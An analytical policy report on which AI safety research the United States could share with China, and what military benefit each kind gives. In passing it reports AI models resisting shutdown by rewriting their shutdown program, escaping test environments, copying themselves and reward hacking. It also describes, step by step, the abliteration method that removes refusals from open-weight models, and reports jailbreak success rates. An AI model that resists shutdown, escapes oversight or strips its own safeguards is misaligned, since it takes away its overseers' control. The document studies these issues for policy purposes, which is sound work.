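Many interpretability researchers use probes, small classifiers that infer from a model's internal activity what information it represents. Representation engineering inserts patterns into that activity to change the model's behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that this can make a model more honest and less inclined to seek power, or the reverse. The technique requires access to the model's internal activity, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has.

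Methods for explaining how a model works can improve it indirectly, by showing engineers why it fails. *Discovering and Explaining the Noncausality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), a paper from China's National University of Defense Technology, examines recognisers trained on MSTAR, an American collection of radar images of military vehicles. It measures how much the background contributes to each answer. The background in these images tends to differ from one type of vehicle to another, so a network can do well by recognising the ground instead of the vehicle. A recogniser with this fault would fail as soon as the vehicles moved somewhere else, and engineers who know about the fault can correct it. Explanation methods therefore carry over to military sensors, and Chinese military researchers already use them.

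At least one good example supports RAND's claim that interpretability has inspired more efficient AI designs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) found components of language models that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used this behaviour to test a kind of model whose computing needs grow more slowly than an ordinary model's as texts get longer. Earlier versions did badly, so the team designed one that could pass. Combined with some standard components, the new design generated text 2.4 times as fast as an ordinary model.

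That kind of gain helps any developer, whatever the model is for. But the researchers who discovered the components could hardly have predicted it, and few interpretability findings have led to anything similar. The risk would be a reason to look closely at papers that explain how a model achieves something efficiently, but a weak reason to restrict work on detecting deception.

### Accepting correction and shutdown

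A capable AI system might resist shutdown because it cannot finish its task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proposes leaving the system unsure whether people want what it is about to do. For example, a robot's plan might have a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Letting the owner decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the owner will stop a bad plan. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, as long as its owner judges well. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

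This research doesn't improve a weapon's aim. It works for any goal, but it would do little for today's drones, which don't tend to resist orders to stop. Their operators lose control when jamming cuts the radio link, and training the software differently won't restore control. At least one PLA unit has asked for an AI agent that can command a group of drones. The research would matter more for such an agent, mainly because it would make commanders more willing to use it.

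Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a system people can correct is also one they can repurpose. Researchers could reduce that risk by separating the ability to stop a system from the ability to redirect it. Someone who steals a drone's codes can do less with it if it accepts only orders to stop, not new targets. But an opponent can still exploit a stop function. If a drone lands whenever it loses contact, for example, the opponent can bring it down by jamming its signal. An army may therefore refuse a safety feature that works in peacetime, or switch it off when a war begins.

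CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts drew up in Track II talks. One practice calls for testing failsafe modes, especially in high-risk autonomous weapons, and for testing resilience in harsh and uncertain environments. Resilience testing would make the weapons more effective as well as safer.

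### A permissive action link for AI

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and one of its members, Jason Matheny, later president of RAND, urged work on an AI equivalent of the permissive action links that lock nuclear weapons. The commission also proposed a dialogue with China on how AI affects stability in a crisis, modelled on an existing US dialogue with Russia.

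The simplest AI lock is a program that requires a code before it starts the model, but an engineer with access to the computer can remove the program. Developers could also train the model to perform badly unless it receives a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) found that a few good examples of the hidden skill were often enough to restore it without the password. The strongest option is probably to encrypt the model's parameters and keep the key inside a tamper-resistant chip that decrypts the parameters only after receiving the right code.

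A lock protects a model's parameters without affecting what the model does with them, so it works for any goal and carries over easily to vehicles. It does not improve a weapon's performance in hostile conditions, but it would let commanders spread drones among many units with less fear that a rogue officer would launch them. Encryption would also stop an opponent from studying the model in a captured drone, which could deprive the United States of useful intelligence in a war.

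An AI lock protects better against theft and mutiny than against accidents, which weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons. Unlike a nuclear lock, which controls whether the weapon can explode, an AI lock controls only whether a drone can take off. Most accidents with autonomous weapons would happen afterwards, when the drone picks the wrong target. A second code just before each attack would prevent more mistakes, but it needs a working radio link, and armies want autonomous drones partly because they expect to lose that link.

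### Can safety and capability be separated?

Ren and colleagues tried to measure how closely safety and capability are correlated. They gave 26 chat models standard tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and the team used it as a capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and −100% means that they are reversed.

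| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses despite attempts to trick it | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinions back | −66.8% |
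| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests largely measured capability. A company could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". In their tests of image classifiers, accuracy on difficult natural photographs rose almost exactly in step with ordinary accuracy, with a correlation of 97.9%. Among adversarially trained classifiers, resistance to deliberate pixel changes had a correlation of −41.8%. The study left out anomaly detection and interpretability, which lacked well-established tests.

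A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, objected that capability and safety might rise together without either causing the other, because newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training. One of the study's co-authors agreed that the correlations do not show cause and effect and that they depend on which models the researchers choose.

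Later work supports that caution. Wang and colleagues found a strong trade-off between two tests of agent safety in seven models, with a correlation of −0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1. When they compared 18 models, the correlation was only 0.02. Scoring also affects such correlations. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. Capability, measured by a general knowledge test, had a correlation of 0.71 with average accuracy on the safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with accuracy on the safe ones. A program that labeled every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on R-Judge's main score.

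A larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), broadly supports the original finding. Across 53 models and 56 tests, scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other tests of the same safety concept. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal was an exception, since models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. The patterns were similar for models released before and after October 2024. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also cites preliminary evidence that more capable agents can be easier to attack.

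These studies are of limited use for deciding which research to share with China. They show which safety scores rise as models become more capable, but not whether a particular safety method would make a given model more capable. To test that, researchers would have to measure the same model's performance before and after applying the method. The studies also measure capability mainly with written questions, which reveal little about a model's ability to do military tasks such as finding a ship on radar.

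Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable, but research on these properties may carry more military risk when shared with China. If a property does improve automatically, China will get it by building better models, and a shared paper gives up little lead time. If it does not, the paper may supply something that China would otherwise lack. Resistance to deliberate attacks on image classifiers is one of the properties Ren and colleagues recommend studying, and a missile needs the same resistance to recognize camouflaged targets.

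### When alignment helps the wrong people

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise a different worry, that alignment could make powerful AI easier to misuse. They consider future systems that surpass people at virtually all intellectual work. Such a system might try to take power from humanity if its goals differed from those its developers intended, but if it reliably did what people wanted, whoever controlled it could use it to dominate everyone else. Few people could carry out a catastrophic plan with a system that ignored their instructions, so successful alignment makes such misuse possible.

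The authors don't think this trade-off is inevitable. A system could in principle follow good instructions and refuse bad ones, but they argue that many current methods give people fine control over a model's behaviour without limiting who has it. Preference training makes a model more helpful, including to someone with harmful aims, and a little further training can remove its tendency to refuse. The developers of constitutional AI, a variant that uses AI feedback, acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Malicious developers are a particular concern because they can retrain a model completely, and a government might force honest developers to do the same.

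Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think robustness research is safer than alignment research. It makes a system's behaviour more stable without determining what that behaviour is, so they see no equally direct way for it to lead to catastrophe. A robust model would also be harder for criminals to trick. They recommend more work on robustness and suggest that alignment papers include a short assessment of dual-use risks. They still consider alignment worth pursuing, and admit that their review covers only a few techniques in a fast-changing field.

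Robustness is the main worry in the military case. It helps a system do what its owner wants even when others try to make it fail, so it benefits outsiders only if the owner's aims are good for them. The people trying to make a company's chatbot fail are mostly criminals, and the public benefits when they are stopped. But those trying to fool a PLA target recogniser include American and Taiwanese soldiers hiding from its missiles.

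Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more worried about alignment research than the military case seems to warrant. A guided missile is already built to hit the target its owners choose, and research on making chatbots follow human values would barely change that. The exception is an AI agent that plans operations or commands other machines. Alignment research could help such an agent follow orders precisely, which would reduce the danger to everyone from misunderstood orders but also make the agent more useful to the military.

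### Where a line can be drawn

Some safety methods barely affect a weapon's performance. Examples include training a chatbot to resist jailbreaks, making a system accept shutdown, and requiring a code to operate it. A laboratory can share these methods with little direct military gain, although shutdown methods and code locks may encourage an army to deploy more AI.

Other methods are harmless enough to share in general form, or too widely known to withhold, and the military gain comes from applying them to a particular weapon. For example, adversarial training is already public, but radar images showing how American decoys look to Chinese sensors are not. The same applies to calibration, detection of unfamiliar input and most interpretability tools. It also applies to formal verification, because an army still has to write specifications and proofs for its own flight software. The sensitive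 part is usually the data, the trained model or the engineering advice that accompanies a paper.

In a few cases, the safety benefit can't be separated from the military one, so anyone who shares the work has to accept both. A Chinese air-defence system that could reliably distinguish an airliner from a bomber, even when someone was trying to deceive it, would be less likely to kill civilians and more likely to shoot down bombers. The two benefits are also inseparable in an AI commander that follows orders exactly and in a discovery that makes every model cheaper to run.

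## Which safety work gives a military little?

Safety work helps a military least when it checks, records or restricts what an AI system does without making the system better at a military task. Defences against jailbreaks fit that description, as do ways to check how much computing power a company has used. But even when a result is useless in a weapon, people who work on it together may give away secrets or gain access to systems they could later attack.

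### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues considered four ways joint safety research could go wrong. It could advance AI everywhere, including in abilities that both countries consider dangerous. It could help the rival more than the country that shares the work. It could expose secrets about other technology, such as weaknesses in the computers that run a power grid. And it could give a hostile partner a chance for sabotage.

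They assessed these risks for verification mechanisms, protocols (agreed procedures and standards), shared infrastructure such as software and computing clusters, and evaluations. The table summarizes their reasoning.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Unlikely if both sides already know the facts they are checking | Inspectors may see chips and security systems | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
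| Protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Very unlikely | Avoidable with a careful choice of subject | Little, though countries may bend standards to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Possible, since it has many uses | Possible, but partners can see how others use it | Possible if it builds on national systems | Partners could plant backdoors or misuse computing power |
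| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | A serious risk for some tests | Depends on the subject | Low for shared questions, higher for joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols are easier subjects for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they did not recommend avoiding the other two.

Verification research gives a military little because it usually confirms or refutes a claim without improving anything. Suppose China promises that a data centre has not used more than 10^26 operations to train a model in the past 90 days. Inspectors count 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the centre could have performed at most 7.8 × 10^25 operations (10,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million). The inspectors can confirm the promise without learning anything about the model's design.

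They might still learn how the centre protects itself, which would interest a spy. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as an example of how to limit this. Its members let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest developing the verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, to prevent sabotage of the tools. Chinese officials would probably insist on something similar. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, though the company denied there were any.

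Infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for other purposes. A shared computing cluster would let academics from both countries study models too large for a university to run, but a partner could also use it to develop something harmful. General software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect, gives away much less. Bucknall and colleagues also see less risk in jointly testing the tools that monitor AI systems than in jointly testing the systems themselves.

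Protocols carry the least technical risk, but they can become political. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards, and China has used this requirement to make foreign companies follow standards that Chinese companies had promoted at the International Telecommunication Union. Bucknall and colleagues consider such cases exceptional.

The study did not assess the benefits of cooperating in any of the four areas. It also left most research on alignment, robustness and interpretability to future work. Its verdicts therefore identify subjects where cooperation is unlikely to leak much, but these may not be the ones most worth sharing.

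### Reporting AI accidents

Standards for reporting AI incidents are among the easiest protocols to share. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss failures that companies don't disclose. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries begin by agreeing on what counts as an incident. They would then have to decide how serious an incident must be before a company reports it, what the report should contain and who should receive it.

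The first *Singapore Consensus* (2025) says countries have an interest in sharing information about serious incidents, as aircraft manufacturers do. The United States could also learn from China. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to design a system.

An incident report can do harm if it contains too much detail. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory's test environment through a flaw in widely used software. A Chinese laboratory that uses the same software needs to know about the flaw quickly, but it does not need the full record of how the agent found and exploited it, which would teach readers how to hack. The report could be split into a short warning for every country and a technical record only for whoever has to repair the software.

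Reports of civilian AI incidents would help the PLA very little, since a chatbot's failure in a bank reveals almost nothing about how a missile will behave. Because they cover only civilian systems, these reports would also omit the accidents most likely to start a war. If a Chinese drone fired on an American aircraft, that would be a matter for military hotlines or the new incident channel between Washington and Beijing.

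### When a test becomes a lesson

Sharing an evaluation can be risky even though it only measures a model, because a developer can turn many tests into training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A set of hard tasks with an automatic score therefore gives a developer much of what they need to teach a model the skill being tested. RAND gives the example of a test for offensive cyber operations.

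ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, shows how this could work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, used it in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The test contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs programs on web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of V8 along with the repair, and builds the most powerful attack it can. The score is how many of 16 abilities the attack achieves, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. This partial credit makes the test more informative, but it would also make it easier to train a model on the test, because a weak model would earn some reward for its first steps.

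China already has ExploitBench, so the decision about whether to share matters for harder tests that nobody has published. CAISI keeps some of its own test questions private and publishes only the results. This warns other countries about a dangerous model without giving them questions they could use to train one.

Developers can also use a test as a target without training on its questions. A government that wants a model to plan cyberattacks can try several designs and keep whichever scores best on a test of that skill. Bucknall and colleagues point out that optimizing for a test in this way would be welcome if the test measured safety.

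The other sensitive part of an evaluation is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. Testers need it because a dangerous model may look harmless if they prompt it badly. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) raised a model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding "Let's think step by step". A technique like that helps anyone who uses the model, for any purpose. The *Singapore Consensus* says that it is in everyone's interest to warn others that a new system could help criminals, but that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities could be sensitive.

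*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) recommends sharing technical advice with China only on tests for evasive abilities, not on tests for offensive abilities such as knowing how to build a biological weapon. Evasive abilities would help an AI system escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server that its developer does not control. The reason given is that a rival could hardly turn a model's disobedience into a weapon against the United States.

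That distinction is useful but less clear than it sounds, because an agent that can break into a server to copy itself can also break into one for its owner. Similarly, Guest and Williams acknowledge that the methods of METR, an organisation that tests whether AI systems can operate and replicate on their own, might help anyone who wants to build better agents.

Some tests avoid both problems. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. Training on it could make a model more or less willing to answer without teaching it any biology. Tests for false or biased statements are similarly harmless, and so are methods for checking whether a model's training data included the test questions.

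Knight and Singer argued in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that the two countries should discuss how to run tests while keeping their tactics and findings to themselves. One of their examples is an experiment in which people with different levels of training try to make a substance in a laboratory, some with an AI model's help and some without. The two governments could agree on laboratory security and on harmless substances to use in place of dangerous ones, without revealing how their experts got useful answers out of the model.

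This would protect secrets about American models but do less to avoid helping the PLA, whose engineers have struggled with this kind of general testing method. Advice on choosing sample sizes or designing realistic trials could help them test a drone. But China already has civilian experts who could give the same advice. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 language models for seven kinds of serious risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the laboratory's methods were converging with American and British ones. Sharing general methods would therefore give up little lead time. The benefit would come mostly from persuading Chinese companies to use them, since the same paper reported that the companies knew about tests for dangerous abilities but had not systematically adopted them.

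If a company mentions in conversation that it has begun testing whether its models can help with biological weapons, listeners may conclude that its newest model can. Guest and Williams call this "unintended capabilities disclosure". This risk is a reason to prepare carefully for meetings, but it does not apply to published work on public models.

### Keeping open models from helping criminals

Misuse safeguards are of almost no use to an army, which wants its models to answer questions about weapons. If the PLA downloads an open-weight model that refuses to answer such questions, its engineers can remove the refusals. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful material can often undo even the best protections against tampering.

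Another technique, known as abliteration, needs no further training. Engineers record a model's internal activity while it reads harmful requests and harmless ones, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, r, that tends to accompany refusal. They scale r to a length of 1 and replace each internal state x with x − (x · r)r, which removes the part of x that points along r. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that this largely stopped 13 open-weight chat models from refusing harmful requests.

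Criminals can do the same, or download a copy that someone else has altered. Refusals in an open-weight model therefore mainly stop people with little skill or patience. Refusals work better when a company runs the model on its own servers, where users cannot change it and the company can add filters.

American tests have found large differences between the two countries' models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published the best-known result in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

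Even if only 8% of attempts succeed, a persistent criminal may eventually get an answer. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who tried ten phrasings of a request would have a 1 − 0.92^10 = 57% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one phrasing will often refuse the next, but good safeguards still slow criminals down more than they stop them.

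Results from 2026 vary between Chinese developers. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that attackers with little skill could bypass DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98–100% of tests on subjects that included biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked without changes.

GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, did much better in some respects. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public attacks hijacked an agent built on it. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks it was given, which ask for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese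 models did.

In July, the British and American testing institutes examined another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The best American models were considerably more capable, so Kimi K3's weak safeguards mattered more than its skill.

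Part of the gap comes from how the companies distribute their models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its online service, but tested the American models with their filters on. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a Concordia AI test in which the provider's filters cut the rate at which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown program from 40% to 12%.

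The most promising safeguard for models that anyone can download is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues consider this the hardest safeguard to undo after release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered documents related to biological weapons out of the training data for a fairly small language model. The model still resisted learning the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on such documents, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. However, it could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

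A paper on filtering dangerous documents out of training data gives an army almost nothing. If the PLA wanted a model that understood nerve agents, it could add documents from its own files. The filter may be more sensitive, because an army could use it to collect dangerous documents instead of discarding them. Laboratories could therefore share the method and its results freely, but take more care with any filter that relies on secret knowledge about weapons.

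Americans would benefit directly if Chinese developers used these methods. A criminal in Ohio can download a Chinese open-weight model as easily as a criminal in Shanghai can. According to Bengio and colleagues, open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models on common benchmarks. Safeguards on American models can therefore keep a dangerous ability from criminals for only about that long, unless the developers of open-weight models add safeguards too.

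Chinese developers have begun to take the problem seriously. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for releasing a model's weights. DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight and closed models on four dangers (cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control). If the model at least matches the best open-weight one on any of these, it must pass further checks, including tests without external filters. If it matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek may release the weights only after documenting a margin of safety. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analyses. Even so, a company with such a policy has a use for better tests and filters.

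One complication is that Chinese and American ideas of misuse differ. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", as Guest and Williams note, so a better filter for bomb-making instructions could also become a better filter for political dissent. The other is that some Chinese developers may have military ties. A November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee has an annex on the PLA Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Publishing a safeguard lets such a company use it without bringing its engineers into an American laboratory.

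### Protecting model weights from theft

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Stronger security for those weights would make it harder for a criminal group to steal a powerful Chinese model and strip out its safeguards. Such security does not improve a model's performance, but it can help a military keep secrets. The PLA could use the same protections for its own models, which would make it harder for American intelligence services to learn what those models can do.

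Losing that knowledge could be dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know whether their rivals are close to building catastrophically dangerous AI, partly so that they can decide when to restrain development together. It proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do. If China secured its laboratories without agreeing to such an exchange, the United States would have to guess how advanced Chinese AI was, and it might race against a Chinese project that did not exist.

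The secrecy a security measure provides depends on which attackers it can stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) defines five levels of security. The first stops amateurs, the third stops criminal syndicates and many insiders, and the fifth is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Advice that helped a Chinese company reach the third level would protect its models from most criminals but not from a determined intelligence service. Much of that advice is ordinary good practice, such as limiting how many employees can copy the weights.

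Detailed advice is also risky for the country that gives it. Guest and Williams warn that detailed information about how a company secures its weights could help others get around its defences. An American laboratory that explained its own system to Chinese counterparts might therefore make its models easier to steal.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest cooperating on standards. Countries have long agreed on cryptographic standards through international bodies while keeping their own systems confidential. They could similarly develop ways for an outsider to confirm that a company protects its model weights properly without seeing the weights or the details of the defences.

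For now, the benefit would be modest, because most leading Chinese developers publish their weights and so have little to protect. That could change if DeepSeek's policy leads it to keep its most capable models on its own servers. A stolen copy would then lack the filters around the original.

### Where the lists of safe topics disagree

Most lists of shareable safety work include agreed danger thresholds, often called red lines. A red line might be the point at which a model can copy itself without permission or give an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. RAND, Guest and Williams, and the *Singapore Consensus* all recommend discussing such thresholds. Knight and Singer propose that the two governments agree on a small set of dangers that plainly threaten both. There is also broad agreement that countries should compare how companies manage risk and be careful with techniques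 for eliciting dangerous abilities.

The lists differ most over technical work. RAND would mostly avoid it in favour of procedures and lessons from running a government safety institute. Knight and Singer would discuss the design of tests and any safeguard that works from outside a model, such as a content filter. They would exclude methods that require access to a model's inner workings, because such methods could reveal how a company built the model.

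Guest and Williams list three technical subjects that they think would do little to make AI more capable. Multi-agent safety is meant to prevent harm when AI systems interact, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010. Power aversion is meant to stop a system from acquiring money or influence it does not need. Anomaly detection, which includes out-of-distribution detection, identifies unusual inputs or behaviour.

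Judged by military gain, only research on power aversion looks clearly safe to share. US Army research shows that an anomaly detector can improve a target recogniser. Work on interactions between AI systems could help the PLA coordinate a drone swarm, although research on trading programs would need a lot of adaptation first. Guest and Williams asked whether a method would make AI models more capable in general, but a method that doesn't can still solve a particular problem for an army.

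Knight and Singer's rule is also an imperfect guide to what a military would gain. It would allow the two countries to discuss "execution guardrails", which check or block an agent's actions. A PLA unit that wanted an AI agent to direct drones might trust it more if it had such a guardrail. The rule could also exclude work on detecting deception inside a model, which has little use in a missile. Knight and Singer's worry about trade secrets makes sense for a closed American model, but a researcher who studies deception in a public Chinese model reveals nothing about how OpenAI or Anthropic builds its own.

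RAND prefers sharing procedures, which protects technical secrets best. But it admits that even procedures may lead to risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. Sharing can therefore increase deployment even when it reveals no technology.

China may also want to discuss other subjects. Knight and Singer attribute the failure of the first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, to a mismatch in expertise and priorities. The United States sent technical specialists, while China sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and American chip controls. A list of research to share that satisfies American security officials will achieve little if China sends nobody who can use it.

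### Does the safest work do enough good?

The strongest objection to these lists is that the safest work to share may do the least for safety. Protocols are safe to share because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. If a Chinese laboratory were about to build an AI system more capable than any human, a shared definition of "incident" would not help its engineers control it. Guest and Williams acknowledge that avoiding leaks may mean giving up some reduction in accidents, but do not try to settle how much is worth giving up.

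*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from RAND's. It argues that all countries have an incentive to spread solutions to alignment, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons. On this view, countries should share the most valuable methods first, even if those methods make a rival's AI more useful.

One reply is that many accidents happen because companies don't use methods they already have. Bengio and colleagues found that existing techniques could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, a standard based on existing methods could prevent more harm than a new discovery, provided companies follow it. But Bengio and colleagues also think developers need stronger incentives and more accountability, which American researchers can't supply in China.

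The objection is weaker for verification, because an agreement may be impossible without it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives the example of the joint American-Soviet measurements of nuclear tests in 1988. The two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974, but it did not enter into force until 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to check compliance. The measurements did not make either country's weapons safer, but they helped make a limit on testing acceptable to both. Methods for checking a limit on AI training could be valuable for the same reason, if the governments want a limit.

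The objection that sharing safety research would strengthen China's military is weakest for safeguards against misuse. Filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data could prevent a catastrophe and would hardly help the PLA. The same is true of making models resist jailbreaks, though that protection is less durable in a model that people can alter. These methods are safe to share because criminals and armies want different things from a model, and that difference doesn't affect how much good the methods do.

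The objection is harder to answer when the danger is loss of control. Misuse safeguards and incident reports would do little to contain a system that was working against its developers, and the alignment methods that might prevent this could also make a military's AI agents more obedient. Guest and Williams allow a similar exception for offensive tests, which could be worth sharing if a rival seemed likely enough to cause an accident and unlikely enough to use the abilities in an attack. The same reasoning would apply to alignment. As Chinese systems become more capable, there is less reason to share only the safest work, but also less assurance that China would use the rest only to prevent accidents.

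## How does safety research reach China, and what do the rules stop?

AI safety research reaches China mostly because researchers publish it. American export rules do not apply to most published work, so engineers in China can legally read most new papers as soon as they come out. The rules mainly restrict unpublished technology, advanced chips, some closed models and dealings with particular Chinese organisations. The American and Chinese governments have held several rounds of talks on AI since 2024, but neither has publicly promised to share technical research.

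### Papers, code and co-authors

Published research reaches Chinese policy advisers as well as engineers. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the *International AI Safety Report* in an essay arguing that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the essay. Bengio chairs the report, and China is among more than 30 countries and international organisations that nominated experts to advise on this year's edition (Bengio, 2026).

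Joint papers are a smaller channel. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as American safety researchers' largest foreign partner and kept that position. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they mostly describe the field before ChatGPT made it prominent. They also classify authors by the country where they work, so a paper by a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford and her supervisor there counts as purely American.

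China also produces a growing amount of its own safety research. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months and identified 11 groups that had written a substantial share of them. The papers' topics included making models forget dangerous knowledge and testing whether models seek power. Monthly output grew 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, a rate that would double it about every 15 months.

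The number of papers is weak evidence of their quality, but their subjects overlap heavily with Western work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* lists Chinese research on whether AI agents can copy themselves, and *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, also from Concordia AI, covers papers on agent security and interpretability. Americans can learn from this work too. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted.

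### Talks outside government

The best-known unofficial talks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They began in Britain in October 2023 and bring together Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

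The dialogues publish their conclusions on their website, so all a PLA engineer could gain by attending is what people tell each other between sessions. Outsiders cannot measure how much is shared this way, but the participants are mostly senior academics discussing policy, which probably limits the engineering detail.

Public conferences overlap with these talks. A safety forum at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 included Bengio and the American sociologist Alondra Nelson alongside Chinese experts such as Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan. Foreign safety institutes can also approach the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was launched in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the institutes in Britain and the United States.

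### What the two governments have agreed

China was reluctant to discuss AI safety at first. A former US official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing gave the Biden administration "a cold shoulder" because it resented American export controls. Beijing later decided that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose by talking. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their 2023 summit, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That meeting achieved little because, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the two sides had expected to discuss different things.

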